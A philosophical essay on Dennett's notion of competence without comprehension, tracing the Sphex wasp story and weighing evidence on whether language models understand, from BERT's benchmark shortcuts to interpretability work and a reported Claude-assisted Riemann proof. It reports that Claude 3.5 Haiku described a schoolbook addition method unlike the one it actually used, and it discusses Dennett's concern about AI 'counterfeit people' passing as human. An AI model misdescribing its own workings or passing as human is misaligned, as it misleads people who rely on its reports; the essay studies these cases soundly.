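For decades, the standard example of competence without comprehension in an insect was a digger wasp called *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to look around before pulling the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to look around again. The story goes that this once happened forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

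Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that cognitive scientists got the story from a popular 1963 book about the brain by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge and coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent. Dennett used or mentioned the story repeatedly over thirty years, including in a book on free will, where the worry is that we might be sphexish ourselves.

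Wooldridge appears to have taken the story from *The Science of Life*, a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. He left out a result reported in the same paragraph. When the Peckhams, who also studied insects, tried the trick on an American *Sphex*, she dragged her prey straight in after they had moved it a number of times.

He also left out the name of the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who invented the test and described it in 1879, which made the story harder to check. Fabre did report forty repetitions with one wasp. But in a second colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three moves, and her neighbours did the same sooner or later. The next day, at a third place, the wasp repeated the check every time. Keijzer found that later studies were just as mixed. Many wasps stop repeating themselves after a few trials, and in some cases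 a wasp has practical reasons to check the burrow again.

Fabre's trick was a good attempt at the fourth step of the procedure, since it changed the wasp's situation to see whether she would adapt. The trouble came later, when people who liked the conclusion repeated one of his results and left out the others. The mixed results don't show that the wasp understands what her inspection is for, because she could give up the extra visit through a simple form of learning. But the claim that she comprehends nothing needs evidence just as much as the claim that she understands. Forty repetitions by one insect could not show that the whole species comprehends nothing, especially when Fabre had already found a colony that behaved differently.

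## Do language models have competence without comprehension?

In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) wrote that the idea of AI surpassing its makers and taking over the world had "the earmarks of an urban legend". In his 2017 book, he still thought superintelligence was far off, but he warned of a nearer danger that people would "over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools" and cede authority to them too early.

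The evidence on that danger is mixed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes a 2024 randomised trial with GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. (A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.) Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. So the doctors who could consult GPT-4 seem to have given it too little authority rather than too much. In a later trial, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the model then combined the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy was 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

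In NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* (2017), the philosopher Alva Noë responded to an interview Dennett gave about the book. Noë took Dennett's worry about dependence seriously, and thought that a collapse of the electricity grid would leave us worse off than people in the 19th century, who knew how to live without it. But he held that even the smartest computers are "our tools". He argued that a self-driving car intends to avoid an obstacle only in the sense that somebody designed it to, while the most primitive organism at least seems to have its own interests, such as light and food. This argument concerns autonomy and leaves comprehension open, since an accountant can serve a client's purposes entirely and still understand the accounts.

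### Dennett on counterfeit people

In May 2023 Dennett published an essay in The Atlantic about AI systems that pass for human, which he called "counterfeit people". He thought they exploit the intentional stance, his term for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, quotes his remark that this habit is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". Dennett had seen this with Cog, a robot that very intelligent people took to be conscious. According to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he wanted "horrific penalties" for disabling the watermarks that would identify the counterfeits.

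A commenter at Daily Nous asked why, if the intentional stance is justified by its usefulness, someone who finds it useful shouldn't treat a counterfeit person as real. A distinction Schliesser drew answers this. We can treat every person as having beliefs and desires, but something we can treat that way need not be a person, since personhood is a moral or legal status. Dennett could therefore oppose counterfeit people without claiming that machines understand nothing.

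Dennett left open the possibility that language models would one day comprehend. *Dr. Daniel Dennett* (Schmidt, 2024), a loosely worded summary of a talk dated March 2024, reports that his first main point was to resist the claim that systems like ChatGPT will never reach "real understanding". The talk was about cherry-picking, as was his essay "We are all cherry-pickers", a draft that Tufts University dates to June 2023. In the essay, Dennett described language models as strangely competent without comprehending, and took them as indirect support for his account of where comprehension comes from. A person who picks the best of several outputs from a model supplies judgement that the model lacks. The essay's title suggests that people do something similar with their own first thoughts, which would fit his Tower of Generate and Test.

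Dennett was writing about the models of 2023. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, with the company's model Claude. Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

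### Four answers

Researchers have long disagreed about whether language models understand anything. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, cite a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some nontrivial sense". In the survey, 51% said yes and 49% said no.

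Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, drawing on Searle's Chinese Room, argued in 2020 that a system trained on text alone learns the form of language but has no way to learn its meaning. In an example from Mitchell and Krakauer, a model can use the word "tickle" correctly but has never felt a tickle. On Bender and Koller's view, a language model is an ignorant machine with an ignorant maker, since training adjusts the network's numbers with no more foresight than natural selection has.

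Mitchell and Krakauer raise the possibility that language models could have a nonhuman form of understanding. They describe human understanding as a matter of compact models of cause and effect that people can build from little data, such as Newton's account of gravity, which replaced the epicycles of ancient astronomy. Language models seem to rely instead on vast numbers of statistical correlations. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call those correlations "spurious", or to call the result competence without comprehension, if they ever produce abilities equivalent to human understanding.

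van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, point out that nobody can observe understanding, even in other people. When we see someone running towards a bus stop, we attribute to them a wish to catch the bus and correctly predict that they will wave at the driver. They think we should judge attributions of understanding to a language model the same way, by whether they help us explain and predict what it does. They accept that scientists may reasonably ask for more, such as a fit with what is known about brains. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential kind that people have. He credits current models with a good deal of functional understanding in bounded domains and none of the other kind.

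Zheng Zhang reversed Dennett's phrase to "comprehension without competence" in the title of a 2025 paper. Zhang argued that language models often state a correct principle but fail to apply it reliably, because their internal pathways for explaining are separate from those for executing.

The philosopher Keith Frankish worked out the idea of degrees in most detail, using Dennett's own theory. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, describes an informal test in which he asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and which town a fan should visit to see where Balzac married. All the answers fitted. Frankish thought nobody could have predicted them without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, and that on this standard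 it has millions of other beliefs. (In another trial it answered Paris.)

Frankish attributed only one desire to the model, which was to play what he called the chat game, in which the player produces replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. He could find no need of the model's that informing or warning anybody would serve. He concluded that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and almost no goals.

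Part of this argument is out of date. Frankish said we need to attribute more desires to people than to chatbots because people's talk is connected to everything else they do, while a chatbot only talks. But developers now connect models to tools, so a model's output can run a search or a program, and the result becomes new input. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, a model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, compared with between 0.00 and 0.44 for models without tools. If a system acts over many steps, predicting what it does may well require attributing more goals to it than playing the chat game, even under Frankish's rule that we should attribute no more than prediction needs.

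### Two older experiments

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, achieved a best score of 77% on a test of arguments, three points below the average for untrained people. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The system has to choose which of two statements fits the argument, "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony".

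Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao showed in 2019 how BERT had done well on the test. Certain words, especially "not", appeared more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so a system could use them to choose an answer without following the argument. Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that these words no longer predicted the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%, about the same as random guessing.

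This is good evidence that BERT did not comprehend the arguments. Someone who thinks understanding comes in degrees can accept it by placing BERT at or near zero on this task. The result doesn't support the idea of a nonhuman kind of understanding, since the correlations stopped working as soon as the items changed. Zhang's reversal doesn't apply, because BERT never output a rule.

It is less clear how far the result extends to other models. Mitchell and Krakauer note that researchers have found shortcuts in several standard tests, and suggest that models with hundreds of billions of parameters could exploit many that nobody has noticed. The warning is fair, but it isn't evidence against a particular model until someone finds the shortcut and removes it from the test, as Niven and Kao did.

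In the other experiment, reported in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on Dennett's works. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and collected four answers to each question from the model without selecting the best. They then asked 425 people to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, where the researchers had expected 80%, and readers of philosophy blogs did so 48% of the time. The researchers also checked the model's answers for overlap with Dennett's texts, to rule out simple copying.

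The experiment tested the judges, so it does not show that GPT-3 understood Dennett's philosophy half as well as he did. It does show that a few paragraphs of convincing philosophical prose are weak evidence about what produced them. All four answers can accept that. One of the questions in the experiment was whether we could build a robot with beliefs. The real Dennett replied that our smart machines have no beliefs, because they are not autonomous agents that can act on them. His reply is closer to Noë's view than one might expect. It is also hard to reconcile with the beliefs that Frankish attributes to ChatGPT, although Frankish reports that Dennett approved of his position.

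### Looking inside the models

The researchers could tell from BERT's score on the altered items that it had used a shortcut. Researchers can also look for a model's method directly in its internal activity. Van Dijk and colleagues point to work by Kenneth Li and others in 2022, who trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Li's group could still read the position of the discs from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, its predicted moves changed to match.

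Neel Nanda and colleagues found something similar in 2023 with clock arithmetic. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine is two. They trained a small network on about a third of the possible sums for a clock with 113 hours. At first it got those sums right and failed on the rest, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After much longer training, it got nearly all the others right too. The researchers examined the network and found that it now treated the numbers as rotations and combined the rotations, which is a general method for such sums.

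Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz built a theory of machine understanding on findings like these in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They distinguish three levels:

- Conceptual understanding: the model has an internal feature that connects the different ways one thing can appear.
- Understanding of the state of the world: the model connects such features into facts, and keeps track as the facts change, as with the Othello board.
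- Principled understanding: the model stops relying on a collection of memorised facts and finds a compact procedure that links them, as with the clock.

They also stress that this is still very different from human understanding, because a model often uses several mechanisms at once for the same task, some principled and some crude.

These results count against the claim that models trained on sequences can only learn surface patterns. A defender of that claim can reply that Othello is a small closed world in which the moves completely determine the board, whereas text doesn't determine what a tickle feels like. That seems right about tickles but is less convincing about arithmetic, where there may be nothing to grasp beyond the relations among the numbers. A follower of Searle can dismiss all of these results, since the man in the Chinese room could carry out the rotations by hand and still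 have no idea what they were for. No discovery about a program's internal workings could change the mind of someone who holds that position, so these results neither undermine nor support it.

Results from a larger model were less tidy. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer. Another works out the last digit from the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and so on.

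The description gives a correct method for addition, but not the one the model used. Whether Claude 3.5 Haiku comprehended its addition therefore depends on whether the question is about arithmetic or the model's own procedure. The model had at least part of an adult's understanding of arithmetic, but its use of a procedure it didn't understand is a clear case of competence without comprehension. Similarly, the antelope may know the predator is dangerous without knowing what its own leap signals.

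People also misreport their own methods. In a well-known experiment from 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Most chose a pair towards the right and said they chose it for its quality. We don't conclude from this that shoppers understand nothing, so we can't conclude it about a model just because it misreports its own method. The addition result fits best with the view that understanding comes in degrees. It also fits Mitchell and Krakauer's suggestion, since few people add by running an estimate and a last-digit rule in parallel.

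Later in 2025, Anthropic tested self-description in newer models in a different way. Jack Lindsey planted the internal pattern for a concept in a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. The experiment didn't retest the finding about addition, but it suggests that models' reports about themselves are sometimes connected to what is happening inside them.

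### Stating a rule and failing to apply it

In one psychological test, a child finds a pencil in a sweet box and then has to say what a friend who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that we have a good idea of what this test measures in children, because we know from experience what it is like to hold two conflicting beliefs in mind. It is much less clear what it measures in a language model.

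Marina Mancoridis and colleagues made this worry precise in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Teachers can test whether a student understands a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who can define a rhyme scheme, for example, can usually recognise one. The same test is valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do.

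The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then scored how well the models used the concepts they had defined correctly, on a scale where 0 means no failures and 1 means doing no better than chance. The failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 each for producing and editing them. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

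These figures support Zhang's label, comprehension without competence, only if being able to state a rule is enough for comprehending it, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Frankish gives the example of "Quarks have half-integer spin", a sentence he would confidently produce in a quiz but could explain only vaguely. Following Dennett, he calls this an opinion, an attitude to a sentence that someone can have with little grasp of what it means. A model that defines ABAB but can't use it may have only an opinion about ABAB. On Dennett's theory, it would then have one competence, defining, but lack another, applying, and its comprehension would be poor because it lacks the second.

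People who deny that models comprehend anything can accept the result even more easily, though they have to explain why the models succeeded as often as they did. The result is mixed evidence for Mitchell and Krakauer's possibility. The gap between defining a concept and using it is certainly nonhuman, since people rarely show it, but it is strange to call it a form of understanding.

The pattern held across models from several companies, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one system. But all seven models were well out of date by late 2026, and the failure rates may not hold for their successors. The method is easy to reuse, since it only requires asking a model for a definition and then checking how the model applies it.

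### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A shortcut like BERT's can't explain the proof, because there were no tell-tale words to give away the answer, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. The proof is also hard to describe as a failure to apply rules that one can state.

It doesn't settle the matter in favour of comprehension, though. Lean itself illustrates Turing's discovery, since it checks proofs about prime numbers by rote. In principle, a system that produced steps blindly and kept the ones that passed would reach a proof as bees reached the hexagon. In practice, blind guessing would do no better here than Poundstone's monkey did with *Hamlet*, so something in Claude must have made promising steps far more likely than useless ones. Those who favour the first answer will call this a very large set of correlations, but they then face Mitchell and Krakauer's question of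 whether "spurious" is still the right word for such correlations. Alpöge also provided some of the direction. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". We can't tell from the finished proof how much of the understanding behind it came from each.

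A better test would change the problem, as Fabre did when he moved the cricket. An examiner could alter one assumption in the proof and ask the model, without access to Lean, which steps no longer hold and how to repair them. A mathematician who understood the proof could answer much of this. If a model could too, for many alterations that nobody had prepared it for, Dennett's Canon would no longer give a reason to withhold the word "comprehension", because that competence is what Dennett meant by the word.
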